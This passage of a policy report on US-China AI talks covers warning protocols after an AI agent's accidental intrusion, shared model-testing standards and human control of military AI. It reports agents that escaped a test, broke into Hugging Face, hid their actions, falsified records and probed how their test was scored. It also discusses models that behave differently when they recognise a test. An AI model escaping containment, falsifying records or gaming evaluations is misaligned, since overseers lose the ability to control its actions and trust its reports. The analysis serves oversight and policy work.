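An agent that read files without damaging anything could stay hidden for much longer, since the hospital would have no reason to look for it. The July agents tried to hide what they had done.

The company would then have to tell the US government. Triolo said that both countries first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Without such a requirement, a company's lawyers may advise it to finish investigating before it tells anyone. In September Bessent said that responsibility for the Hugging Face attack lay with OpenAI's management rather than "a swarm of agents" (translated from the Hong Kong Economic Journal's Chinese report). He was right to hold the company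 responsible, but his statement makes the lawyers' advice more tempting, because executives may now see a quick report as an admission of guilt. A rule that punished late reports more severely than the accident itself would reduce this problem.

Next, officials in Washington would need to decide whether to warn Beijing. They would have to ask the intelligence agencies whether the intrusion was really one of their operations, and the agencies might be slow to answer. Someone would object that a warning would reveal what the model can do. Another official might suggest waiting to see whether the Chinese find out themselves. If nobody had settled in advance who makes the decision, these arguments could take longer than the company's investigation. An agreed threshold would help because officials would only have to establish whether the incident met it.

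The message could be short. It should include when the agent entered the hospital's network, which American servers it used, whether the company has shut it down, and a technical contact. But it might go to the wrong office. If the channel ends at the trade ministry, someone there must forward the warning to the people investigating the intrusion, who may work for the police or the internet regulator. If that takes too long, the investigators could spend a night looking for an attacker when the ministry already has the explanation.

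The reply would depend on how much freedom the Chinese duty officer has. If he is allowed to acknowledge messages, the Americans would at least get a response, unlike in 2001 and 2023, when their calls went unanswered. Beijing might then ask for records of what the agent did, accept an offer of help or publicly accuse the United States of attacking a hospital. If patients had died, public anger would make it hard for Beijing to resist making the accusation. An accusation could discourage Washington from sending the next warning.

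### Telling an accident from an attack

A Chinese official who received this message would have good reason to doubt it, because any government caught hacking a foreign hospital could claim that an AI agent had escaped from a test. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it is unclear how Beijing or Washington would reassure the other in such a case. American and Chinese experts had encountered the same problem in their Green-Land and Blue-Land exercise.

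The content of the warning can help. Correct times and server addresses show that the sender has the agent's records, but a deliberate attacker would have those too. A warning is more convincing if the sender gives the hospital a list of every account and hidden entrance the agent created, so that the hospital can close them. An intelligence service would lose its access by sharing that list, whereas a company that had caused an accident would lose nothing. Chinese investigators could check the list against their own findings, and if they found an entrance missing from it, they would have a reason to distrust the rest.

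A warning is also hard to dismiss as a cover story if it arrives before the hospital has noticed anything, because the sender could have stayed silent. The same message looks much more like an excuse if it arrives a week after the hospital's computers failed. This is the strongest argument for sending a first notice quickly, even an incomplete one.

Investigators could then look at what the agent was trying to do. After the July attack, METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, examined the agents' behaviour and concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their test was being scored. An agent that searched a hospital's systems for something connected with its test would be consistent with an accident. One that copied the medical records of Party officials,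 or left itself a way back in and then kept quiet, would look like a spy whatever Washington said.

Such evidence would have limited power to persuade Beijing. METR published its findings on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI had traced the attack, which is far too slow for the first days of a crisis. METR is also American, and Chinese officials might trust it no more than they trust the company. The records may be unreliable too, since the July agents falsified some. Beijing would want copies that the agent could not have changed, for example from the company's cloud provider, and the company would have to keep them before anything went wrong.

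A second accident would be harder to explain than the first. If American AI agents kept getting into Chinese hospitals, Beijing would conclude that Washington was either lying or unable to control its companies, and might respond much the same way in either case.

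## Whether the talks can produce shared standards for testing AI models

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from a test, so how companies test their models matters to other governments too. In his November speech, Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards work.

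The phrase "best practices" can cover subjects other than model testing. In May, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested that the two sides share best practices on AI's effects on society, such as youth employment, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin in November, wanted the governments to discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Unlike talks about youth employment, which would place no burden on AI companies, a requirement to pass a test could delay a product.

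### From common terms to accepting each other's results

Cooperation on testing could take six forms, listed from easiest to hardest. The examples concern a test of how well a model can hack.

| Form | What the two sides would do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Common terms | Agree on what words mean | Both define an "autonomous" attack as one that no person steers |
| Published methods | Explain how they test | Each lists the tools the model had and how long it could work |
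| Agreed risk thresholds | Name a result that should cause alarm | A model takes over a company network in half of its attempts |
| Same test, run separately | Use the same tasks on their own models | Both build the same simulated network |
| Joint testing | Examine one model together | American and Chinese staff watch the same run |
| Mutual recognition | Accept the other side's result | A model that passed in Shanghai needs no American test |

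The Brookings and Tsinghua glossaries already cover some terms, and Beijing seems interested in going further. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November US-China AI dialogue will discuss"). The piece lists three directions for the talks, starting with a shared way of classifying and grading AI risks. It argues that the two sides cannot discuss more complicated rules until they agree on which risks are major and which model behaviour is a serious loss of control.

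Published methods matter because a model's score depends on how the tester sets up the test. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, says its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of programming problems, tend to be lower than other testers'. It attributes this to differences in the instructions, the software around the model and the amount of text the model may produce. Without those details, Chinese officials could not tell whether a model scored low on an American test because it was weak or because the test was strict.

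Thresholds are harder because a government that accepts one must decide what to do when its own company's model reaches it. The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 said no AI system should carry out cyberattacks, but testers need a measurable threshold. CAISI and its British counterpart have used a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The strongest closed model has completed it in six or seven out of ten.

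The strongest closed model, presumably an American one, would therefore have exceeded a threshold of success in half of all attempts, but Kimi K3 would not. The testers had switched off the safeguards on the American closed models to measure their full ability. If the threshold applied to models as companies release them, the American models might pass because their safeguards could block hacking requests. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block hacking at all. Each government would have reason to prefer the rule that favours its own companies.

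If a test's questions are public, testers can run it separately without any agreement. CAISI ran GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, on the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro to make sure it had set the model up properly, and it reproduced the result the developer had reported.

So far, only allies have tested AI models jointly. The American and British AI institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in 2024 and assessed Kimi K3 in July 2026. Mutual recognition of test results between Washington and Beijing is much further off, because it would in effect let each government decide which models are safe enough for the other's citizens.

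### Who would do the work

In Washington, the work would probably go to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. It writes guidance on testing and publishes evaluations of both American and Chinese models.

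CAISI's closest partner is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). UK AISI has tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on individual hacking skills and on longer attacks against simulated networks. Both were founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, along with the institutes of Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. China is not a member. In a pilot exercise, the members used test software from Britain and Singapore. CAISI used the British program, Inspect, to test DeepSeek V4 Pro. Inspect is open-source, so a Chinese laboratory could use it without joining the network.

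China has no single counterpart to CAISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared in public at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, represents China in contacts with foreign safety institutes. It is a network of universities, laboratories and state research bodies rather than a testing agency with a large staff of its own.

TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025. The framework covers many risks, including the misuse of AI to make weapons and the loss of human control. It suggests grading a system's risk by how capable it is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. An American test that measures only capability would therefore not be enough to grade a system's risk under the framework.

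The work of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, is closer to CAISI's. Its 2025 risk report assessed American and Chinese models for seven kinds of danger, including cyberattack, deception and self-copying. The laboratory sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones and placed no model in the red. It could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks.

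China's industry ministry has a research academy that also works on AI safety. It drew up voluntary safety commitments, and 17 Chinese companies signed them in the first round, according to Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*

If Beijing sent only the association, CAISI's testers might be talking to people who could not discuss the details, as some Americans felt had happened in Geneva. The Shanghai laboratory could explain its tests but could not make them a national standard, so a useful Chinese team would need people from both the laboratory and TC260.

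### What CAISI's DeepSeek results show

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and concluded that it was about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own figures put it level with American models that were about two months old. The table shows why the choice of test matters.

| Test | Subject | Held back from the public? | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
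| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | No | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | No | 96% | 90% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | No | 71% | 32% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | Mostly | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench | Programming | Yes | 78% | 44% |

The gap is large on both tests that testers keep private, possibly because DeepSeek's model had seen some public questions, or similar ones, during training. But the gap is also large on the hacking test, which uses challenges from a university's online platform, so secrecy does not fully explain it. The model may be better at exam questions than at longer practical tasks. DeepSeek also chose which results to report, whereas CAISI committed to its list of tests in advance.

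To combine the results, CAISI treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, then converts ability into points, with every 200 points tripling the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, which means the American model had more than ten times the odds of solving a given task.

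CAISI gave equal weight to hacking, programming, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. A Chinese institute could legitimately give more weight to mathematics and would then find a smaller gap. China Daily reported that Bloomberg Intelligence, which compares benchmark scores, put leading Chinese models only about 3 per cent behind their American rivals in early October. Both this figure and CAISI's could be right, because one measures a difference in scores and the other a delay in months, and they describe models from different times of year. Publishing the weightings and methods would at least show officials where the estimates differ.

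### Tests as part of the competition

Even accurate tests can serve a competitive purpose, and a Chinese official could easily see CAISI's evaluations as part of the American effort to win customers. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* says that DeepSeek's earlier models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, and warns of risks to US national security. The later evaluation was less one-sided. CAISI called DeepSeek V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested and found it cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests.

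Relations between the two AI industries make suspicion worse. In July 2026 a White House official, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot AI of copying abilities from an Anthropic model by distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. *China says AI progress driven by ‘self-reliance’* (Gokce, 2026) reported that China's Foreign Ministry credited "self-reliance" for the country's progress and objected to "politicizing and instrumentalizing" technology. The ministry was responding to the accusation rather than to CAISI's tests, but it would probably say much the same about an unfavourable American evaluation.

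Bessent has also tied the American approach to American values. In May he spoke of putting in "US best practices, US values" and said the United States would "roll those out to the world", according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. He also doubted that the two countries would be talking if China were ahead. Yuyuan Tantian wants China to participate fully in the discussion and other countries to have a say. Beijing might quietly copy a good American testing method, but it is unlikely to endorse one that Washington presents as an expression of American values.

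Officials could reduce this problem by comparing how they test for a given danger without discussing whose model scored higher, which is close to what MacCarthy and Schonander proposed. CAISI could still publish its evaluations. Chinese officials might still object to them, but they would not have to accept a ranking to discuss a method.

### A test for help with biological weapons

Suppose both governments want to know whether a new model would help someone with little training make a dangerous virus. Testers could ask it to solve problems that come up in laboratory work and compare its answers with those of experts. They could also run a trial in which beginners attempt a harmless but similar task, some with the model and others with only the internet. If the group with the model does much better, the model probably gives real help. The trial is closer to the actual danger but takes longer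 and costs more.

The two sides could share a large part of either test without sharing the hazardous information in it.

| Part of the test | Can they share it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure, such as the number of attempts and whether safeguards are on | Yes | It describes how to run the test, not how to make a virus |
| Techniques for getting the best answers from a model | Only well-known ones | The same techniques can make a rival's model more useful |
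| Questions and correct answers | No | They would help a weapon maker, and models could learn them |
| Scoring scale and rules for graders | Yes | A grader can follow the same scale with different questions |
| Experts' average score | Yes | It shows how hard the questions are |
| Reporting format | Yes | Both sides can fill in the same headings |

A good set of test questions is partly a guide to what a weapon maker would need to know. It also stops working once developers have seen it, because a model trained on the answers can score well from memory. Each government would therefore have to write its own questions and keep them secret.

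Raw scores would then be hard to compare, since one set of questions would be harder than the other. One solution would be for both governments to test the same open-weight model as a reference and report how much better the new model did. The figures below are invented.

| | American questions | Chinese questions |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model's score | 40% | 20% |
| New model's score | 70% | 47% |
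| Reference model's odds of success | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| New model's odds of success | 2.33 | 0.89 |
| New odds divided by reference odds | 3.5 | 3.5 |

On both sets of questions, the new model has 3.5 times the reference model's odds of answering correctly, so its scores of 70 and 47 per cent are consistent. In CAISI's formula the odds are e^(θ − δ), so dividing one model's odds by the other's cancels the difficulty δ and leaves only the difference in ability θ. The comparison works only if the questions within each set are about equally hard and the two sets measure the same skill. If the American questions were about planning and the Chinese ones about laboratory mistakes, the ratios could differ even if both tests were sound.

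A short report could include the model version, whether its safeguards were on, the number of attempts, the ratio to the reference model, and whether the result crossed an agreed threshold. If a government thought the ratio revealed too much about an unreleased model, it could report only whether the result crossed the threshold. Officials should probably exchange reports on open-weight models in confidence, because if they said publicly that one of these models was unusually good at this, terrorists would know which one to download.

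Agreeing on a shared threshold would still be difficult. The Shanghai laboratory's yellow zone for biological risks reflects its own judgement of how much help from a model is worrying, and CAISI might choose a different threshold. The two teams could test the same published models and see which ones exceed one threshold but not the other.

### What rivals can safely share

Bucknall and colleagues considered four dangers in working with a rival on AI safety. The work could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, reveal other secrets or give the rival a chance to do damage. They judged research on verification and shared protocols easier to manage than shared infrastructure or evaluations. They put testing among the harder subjects even though one of the two lead authors, Saad Siddiqui, has reason to want cooperation. He works for the Safe AI Forum, which helps run the international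 scientists' dialogues.

Protocols are easier because they mostly record what both sides already know. Verification means checking a claim, for example that a developer trained a model on a particular set of data. An evaluation, by contrast, may reveal an ability that nobody knew about, and may require techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Testers once found that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its answers on many tasks, and developers later built that instruction into some products.

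Chinese weapons scientists had a similar worry in the 1990s when they declined to exchange data on ground tremors with American laboratories. For AI tests, the two sides could limit the exchange to published techniques. They could also wait until a company has released a model before discussing how they tested it. Waiting would protect secrets, but the discussion would come too late to influence the release.

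Joint testing is riskier because it may require access to the test systems and the models, and a partner could tamper with either. Washington also worries about distillation, in which one model is trained on another's answers. On 8 September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of using "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation to extract abilities from US models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). A joint test would give Chinese staff a supply of answers from an American model, possibly one without safeguards. Limiting the number of questions would reduce the risk, but American companies would probably still refuse.

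Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals avoid military and other sensitive subjects by testing for things like false or biased content. That could be one of the worst places for the United States and China to start. Under TC260's standard for chatbots, developers should check whether answers undermine "core socialist values" or the authority of the state, while CAISI treats censorship in DeepSeek's models as a risk. A model that refuses to say what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989 has behaved correctly under the Chinese rules and badly by the American measure, and a better scoring method will not resolve that disagreement.

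The two governments can leave political content out of shared testing standards. Each already has its own reasons to worry about biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI agents that escape control, and tests for these risks do not depend on views of the Communist Party. Chinese regulators would still use their political tests within China.

### Checking the other side's results

Even when the two sides use the same test, either could exaggerate its model's safety or hide a bad result. Washington can check more than Beijing can, because many leading Chinese models have open weights. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented computers without relying on the company's figures. A Chinese laboratory cannot do this with GPT-5.5 because its weights are not public.

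In the Kimi K3 assessment, the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent on a test that uses 41 flaws in the Chrome browser, while Kimi K3 averaged 32.2 per cent. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 never did. The American scores came from versions without the usual safeguards. The public cannot get those versions, so Chinese testers would have to take the scores on trust.

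Researchers are working on ways for outsiders to confirm a test result without seeing everything behind it. A developer and a tester could each record a digital fingerprint of the model and the questions before the test, so that an inspector could later check that nobody had swapped either one. Another approach is a sealed computer system in which the model's owner cannot see the questions, the tester cannot copy the model, and only the agreed score comes out. NIST reports that CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for computing on data its users cannot see.

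The designers of such a system could hide a way to cheat in it. Bucknall and colleagues recommend developing it in public and paying people who find flaws, but the two governments would also have to trust the chips it runs on. The 1992 Open Skies Treaty dealt with a simpler version of this problem. It let countries fly over each other's territory with cameras and other sensors of an agreed resolution, so each country knew in advance how much detail the others could see. Nobody has yet designed an AI test with similar agreed limits that two hostile governments would both accept.

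### Where testers could start

The most promising subjects for the first exchanges may be testing problems that both countries share. At the Brookings event that China Daily covered, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace suggested discussing models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Such a model could refuse dangerous requests during evaluation and then comply with the same requests in ordinary use. Testers can look for this by comparing how a model handles two versions of a task, one that is obviously a test and one that looks like ordinary work.

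American and Chinese testers could compare how well this method works without exchanging models. They would have to keep some of the disguised tasks secret, because future models trained on published examples might recognise them.

Sheehan also raised the question of how to build a sandbox (a closed environment for running a model) that the model cannot escape. After the July break-in, this may be the easiest subject for showing a common interest. Teams could share advice on separating a test network from the internet, limiting what an agent may connect to and stopping it quickly if it escapes. They would have to fix any newly discovered flaw before describing it, but general advice on containment reveals little about how capable a model is. Each side could also try the advice on its own machines, without having to trust the other's test results.

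## Whether the talks can cover military AI

An American tester can download and run a Chinese company's AI model, but nobody outside the PLA can do that with a Chinese warship's software. Agreements on military AI therefore rest largely on promises. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made such a promise about nuclear weapons in Lima in November 2024. According to Scott Bessent, Donald Trump and Xi made a broader one in Shenzhen two years later.

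### What the presidents agreed in Lima

Biden and Xi met on 16 November 2024, during the annual summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The White House said they had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and called for care in developing military AI. China's official summary made the same point about nuclear weapons, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

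According to Jake Sullivan, the two summaries matched because officials had spent more than a year settling the language. The promise required little of either government, since neither had shown any wish to let a machine launch its nuclear weapons, and the United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. But Beijing accepted it four months after suspending the official nuclear talks, so by discussing AI, the two governments were able to agree on something nuclear when they could agree on little else.

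The Lima statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information used to make it. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report false and told his superiors. If AI software had filtered the satellite data and given Petrov a confident summary, he might have had less reason to doubt the warning, even though a human would still have made the decision.

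### What Bessent announced after Shenzhen

Bessent discussed the Shenzhen understanding on CNBC on 20 November 2026, the day after the presidents met. He had travelled with Trump, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. In the interview, which The Straits Times carried, he described the understanding in three ways that would have quite different effects. "SI" is the Trump administration's abbreviation for AI.

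| Bessent's words | What they would cover |
|---|---|
| "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | Every decision, even a ship's gun firing at a missile |
| SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" | Large actions from start to finish |
| "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | Only the order to begin |

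Under the last version, a general could approve a campaign and leave every strike in it to machines. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An algorithm must not decide on life and death") asked whether a commander would have to confirm each attack, which Bessent did not explain.

VOA found no written statement that mentions the agreement. HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump* ("Xi's message after the meeting with Trump") relays the Chinese account, which includes Xi's call for human control over AI but doesn't mention weapons. DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?* reported that Xi had used nearly the same phrase at the White House in September while talking about AI development in general. His words in Shenzhen are consistent with Bessent's account but don't confirm it.

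Trump was vaguer than Bessent. He told NBC that he and Xi thought at least some minimum limits on AI were a good thing. When asked what the minimum was, he said they had not discussed definitions (張, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*, "Trump says he and Xi agreed that some limits on AI are good"). The Epoch Times asked the White House for more detail but had received none by publication (Frudd, 2026).

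Bessent probably did not invent the understanding, and Beijing does not appear to have contradicted him. But officials cannot act on an understanding that only one government has described. The Lima statement is much narrower but is a stronger commitment because both governments published it.

### What a usable text must define

A text on military AI would first have to list the decisions it covers. The word "major" is a poor guide, because a single missile that sinks a patrol boat could start a war. A list based on consequences would be easier to apply, and might include any attack on the other country's territory, satellites, or crewed ships and aircraft.

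The text would also have to specify what the human must do and know. Somebody who presses a button whenever a light turns green is involved in the decision but contributes nothing to it. The American glossary from the Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue sets a higher standard by requiring operators to be able to judge whether an attack is lawful. American legislators have found this hard to put into law. A Senate defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI unless people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not define that judgment, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

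Warning and targeting aids are the hardest part of the definition. They do not fire weapons, so a government could leave them out and still claim that humans make every decision. But they shape the beliefs behind those decisions. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, the United States struck a girls' school that its data listed as a military facility. NOTUS reports that the data was out of date. That error did not require AI, and a person who trusts a wrong label will approve the wrong target whether the label came from a clerk or a machine. AI makes the problem more serious by producing many more targets for people to check. Anthropic's model Claude reportedly helped the American military carry out 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war.

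Finally, the text would need a rule for whether a weapon holds fire or shoots when nobody answers a request to strike in time. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, describes cases in which an officer has only seconds to authorise a strike. Commanders can avoid the problem by giving permission in advance, for example by letting a ship's guns fire at anything that enters a certain area during the next hour. The two governments would have to decide whether that counts as human control.

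### A fast boat at night

Suppose an American destroyer is sailing in the South China Sea at night when its radar detects a small boat six nautical miles away, heading straight for it at 40 knots. The captain wants to stop any attacker before it comes within two miles, a distance this boat will reach in six minutes. Software on the destroyer compares the boat's track, camera image and radio signals with past cases and, after two minutes, recommends a strike.

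The captain now has four minutes. The software's makers have told him that it recommends a strike on 99 per cent of attackers and only 1 per cent of harmless boats. To judge a recommendation, he also needs to know how common attackers are. The figures below are invented, and each row assumes 100,000 boats approaching in the same way.

| Situation | Attackers | Correct strike recommendations | Wrong strike recommendations | Chance that a recommendation is correct |
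|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime, 1 boat in 1,000 is attacking | 100 | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| War seems close, 1 boat in 10 is attacking | 10,000 | 9,900 | 900 | 92% |

The same software is usually wrong in peacetime and usually right when war is close. The captain cannot use it to work out which situation he is in, because past data is a poor guide to a new crisis. His knowledge of that week's politics may matter more than anything on the screen. He could also use the four minutes to radio a warning, fire a flare and see whether the boat turns away.

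The questions about definitions produce different results here depending on how strictly the two governments answer them.

| Question | Loose answer | Strict answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the decision count? | No, it is one missile against one boat | Yes, the boat may belong to the other navy |
| What must the captain do? | Confirm the recommendation | Look at the evidence and try to warn the boat |
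| What must he know? | What the software recommends | How often it is wrong and what it relied on |
| Does the software count? | No, it only gives advice | Yes, it is part of the decision to fire |
| What if time runs out? | The ship fires under permission given earlier | The ship fires only if the boat comes within a set distance |

Under the loose answers, the captain could follow a machine's instruction to sink a Chinese fishing boat, and Washington could still say that a human had been in control. Most of the strict answers would still let him defend his ship. They would require him to use the available time well, which navies already try to do. The fixed distance is the most difficult, because a boat that fires a missile can attack from much farther away than one packed with explosives. No navy would accept a limit that made its ships wait to be hit, so the two sides would probably have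 to leave self-defence to the captain and regulate the steps before it.

An enemy might also try to deceive the software. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, which the Federation of American Scientists has summarised, lists jamming, decoys and false signals among the possible causes of failure. A third party that wanted a war between the United States and China could make a harmless boat look like an attacker.

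### What American policy allows

The Pentagon's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, last revised in January 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not apply to cyber tools or to systems that are not weapons, so it may not cover software that only recommends a strike. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system.

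The directive bans no type of autonomous weapon, as War on the Rocks points out. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, though the Pentagon can waive this review in an urgent case. Weapons that defend a crewed ship against a sudden attack are exempt if an operator is watching and they target objects rather than people. The 2023 revision added ethical principles and a flowchart but no major new limits, according to Breaking Defense.

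War on the Rocks also objects to the phrase "human in the loop", because it suggests that somebody supervises a weapon continuously. Many conventional weapons don't work like that either, since nobody can call back a shell. On this view, the judgment that matters is the commander's before releasing the weapon. That is reasonable for a missile that flies for two minutes towards a known target, but less convincing for a drone that searches an area for hours, because the situation may have changed by the time it finds something.

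Trump ordered another revision in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to complete it and required a review every year afterwards. The deadline passed in early September, and the 2023 text appears to be the latest public version. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a policy on this technology might be out of date within six months. An agreement with China that borrowed American definitions could go out of date just as quickly, and two governments take much longer than one to revise a text.

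Other American documents suggest that the military wants more autonomy. In April 2026 it revised its unpublished doctrine on choosing targets. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, Bloomberg reviewed the document, which describes a future change from humans starting an action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and possibly to completely autonomous systems if wars become fast enough. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The official was describing current practice, so the reply and the doctrine can both be true.

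The Pentagon has also resisted limits from its suppliers. Since January it has wanted AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. It took coercive steps against Anthropic when the company refused to remove safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Beijing could fairly ask why Washington would accept a limit from a rival government after refusing it from an American company, and the answer would be that China would have to accept the limit too.

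### What China has told the United Nations

In 2018 China told a UN meeting on conventional weapons that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It also submitted a definition that requires five features: the weapon is lethal, works without any human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once it has started, kills regardless of circumstances, and can learn in ways that exceed what its makers expected.

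Hardly any army would want such a weapon. In a 2022 paper, China called weapons with these features unacceptable and other autonomous weapons acceptable if they remained under human control. A drone that finds and attacks its own targets but has an off switch could count as acceptable. China can therefore support a ban without giving up much that it is likely to build. More generously, Beijing may have chosen the narrowest definition because it was the most likely to win agreement. Either way, the ban would not cover the software on the destroyer.

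The United States has opposed a new treaty and argued that the existing laws of war are enough. In February 2023 it launched its own non-binding text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Countries that join promise to test military AI, train the people who use it, and be able to switch off systems that behave unexpectedly. More than 50 have joined, but China has not. The first version also called for human control over nuclear weapons, but Washington removed that passage before other countries joined that November.

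### Three summits on military AI

The two governments have made different choices at international summits on the military use of AI, which began in The Hague in 2023.

| Summit | Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | A general call for responsible use | Joined | Joined |
| Seoul, September 2024 | A more detailed "blueprint for action" | Joined | Did not join |
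| A Coruña, February 2026 | A set of principles on military AI | Did not join | Did not join |

All these texts are non-binding. China declined to endorse the Seoul blueprint, which included human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but accepted that principle in Lima two months later. Beijing may have disliked other parts of the blueprint. It may also prefer to make such promises directly to Washington, negotiating every word as an equal, rather than sign a text largely written by American allies. If so, bilateral talks could produce commitments that the summits cannot.

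The United States refused to join in 2026, after a change of president. Only 35 of the 85 countries present in A Coruña joined, so the two largest military powers, the United States and China, were in the majority that did not.

### The forces each side is building

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in September 2026 that he would create an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the American military's scattered drone programmes. The command should begin work by 1 October 2027, and the Pentagon plans to propose a commander to Trump by 7 January (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The army wants to speed up the fielding of autonomous combat vehicles, artillery and reconnaissance systems by fiscal year 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

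China showed large uncrewed submarines, combat drones and armed robots at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. The parade did not show how well the equipment works or how much it does without an operator. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the PLA wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its opponents. The American targeting doctrine likewise cites adversaries' progress in AI as a reason for more autonomy. Each military therefore expects the other to reduce the time its officers spend thinking, which gives it a reason to do the same.

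The pressure on captains to decide quickly is the strongest argument for an agreement and also a reason to expect one to fail. Both countries would be safer if their captains had four minutes to decide instead of one. But a country that slowed down alone could lose the first battle, and neither can check whether the other is keeping its promise.

### Why outsiders cannot check the software

A rule that drones must wait for an operator's approval before attacking would be harder to verify than a limit on missile silos or warheads, which satellites and inspectors can count. A drone that waits for approval looks exactly like one that doesn't, and its owner could remove the need for approval with a software update on the first day of a war. Even an inspector with full access to the drone in peacetime would learn only what it did on the day of the visit.

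Inspectors could instead check records after an attack. Each weapon would record what it detected, what it recommended, and when a person approved the strike. The military would keep the record secret but immediately give the other side a digital fingerprint of it, as in the proposals for AI tests. In a dispute, the military could reveal that one record. This would help establish what happened to the boat. However, it would not prove that the captain had thought about the recommendation before confirming it, and it would work only if the military agreed to reveal the record. A government could also fail to report some weapons.

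Neither military is used to this kind of openness. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked the Pentagon how it had applied its directive to particular weapons, a spokesperson refused to comment. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a rival who knew what makes the software recommend a strike could learn how to avoid or cause one.

The Pentagon does not always know what safeguards its own AI projects will have. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 military AI projects, some of them at an early stage. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems once in use, and four said their requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. The office that teaches those principles had filled only three of its 10 posts, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't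 always followed, report shows* (2026). American negotiators would have trouble assuring Beijing about safeguards that the Pentagon's project managers cannot describe. Comparable information about the PLA is not public, so Washington would have even less evidence for judging China's assurances.

### Who would have to attend

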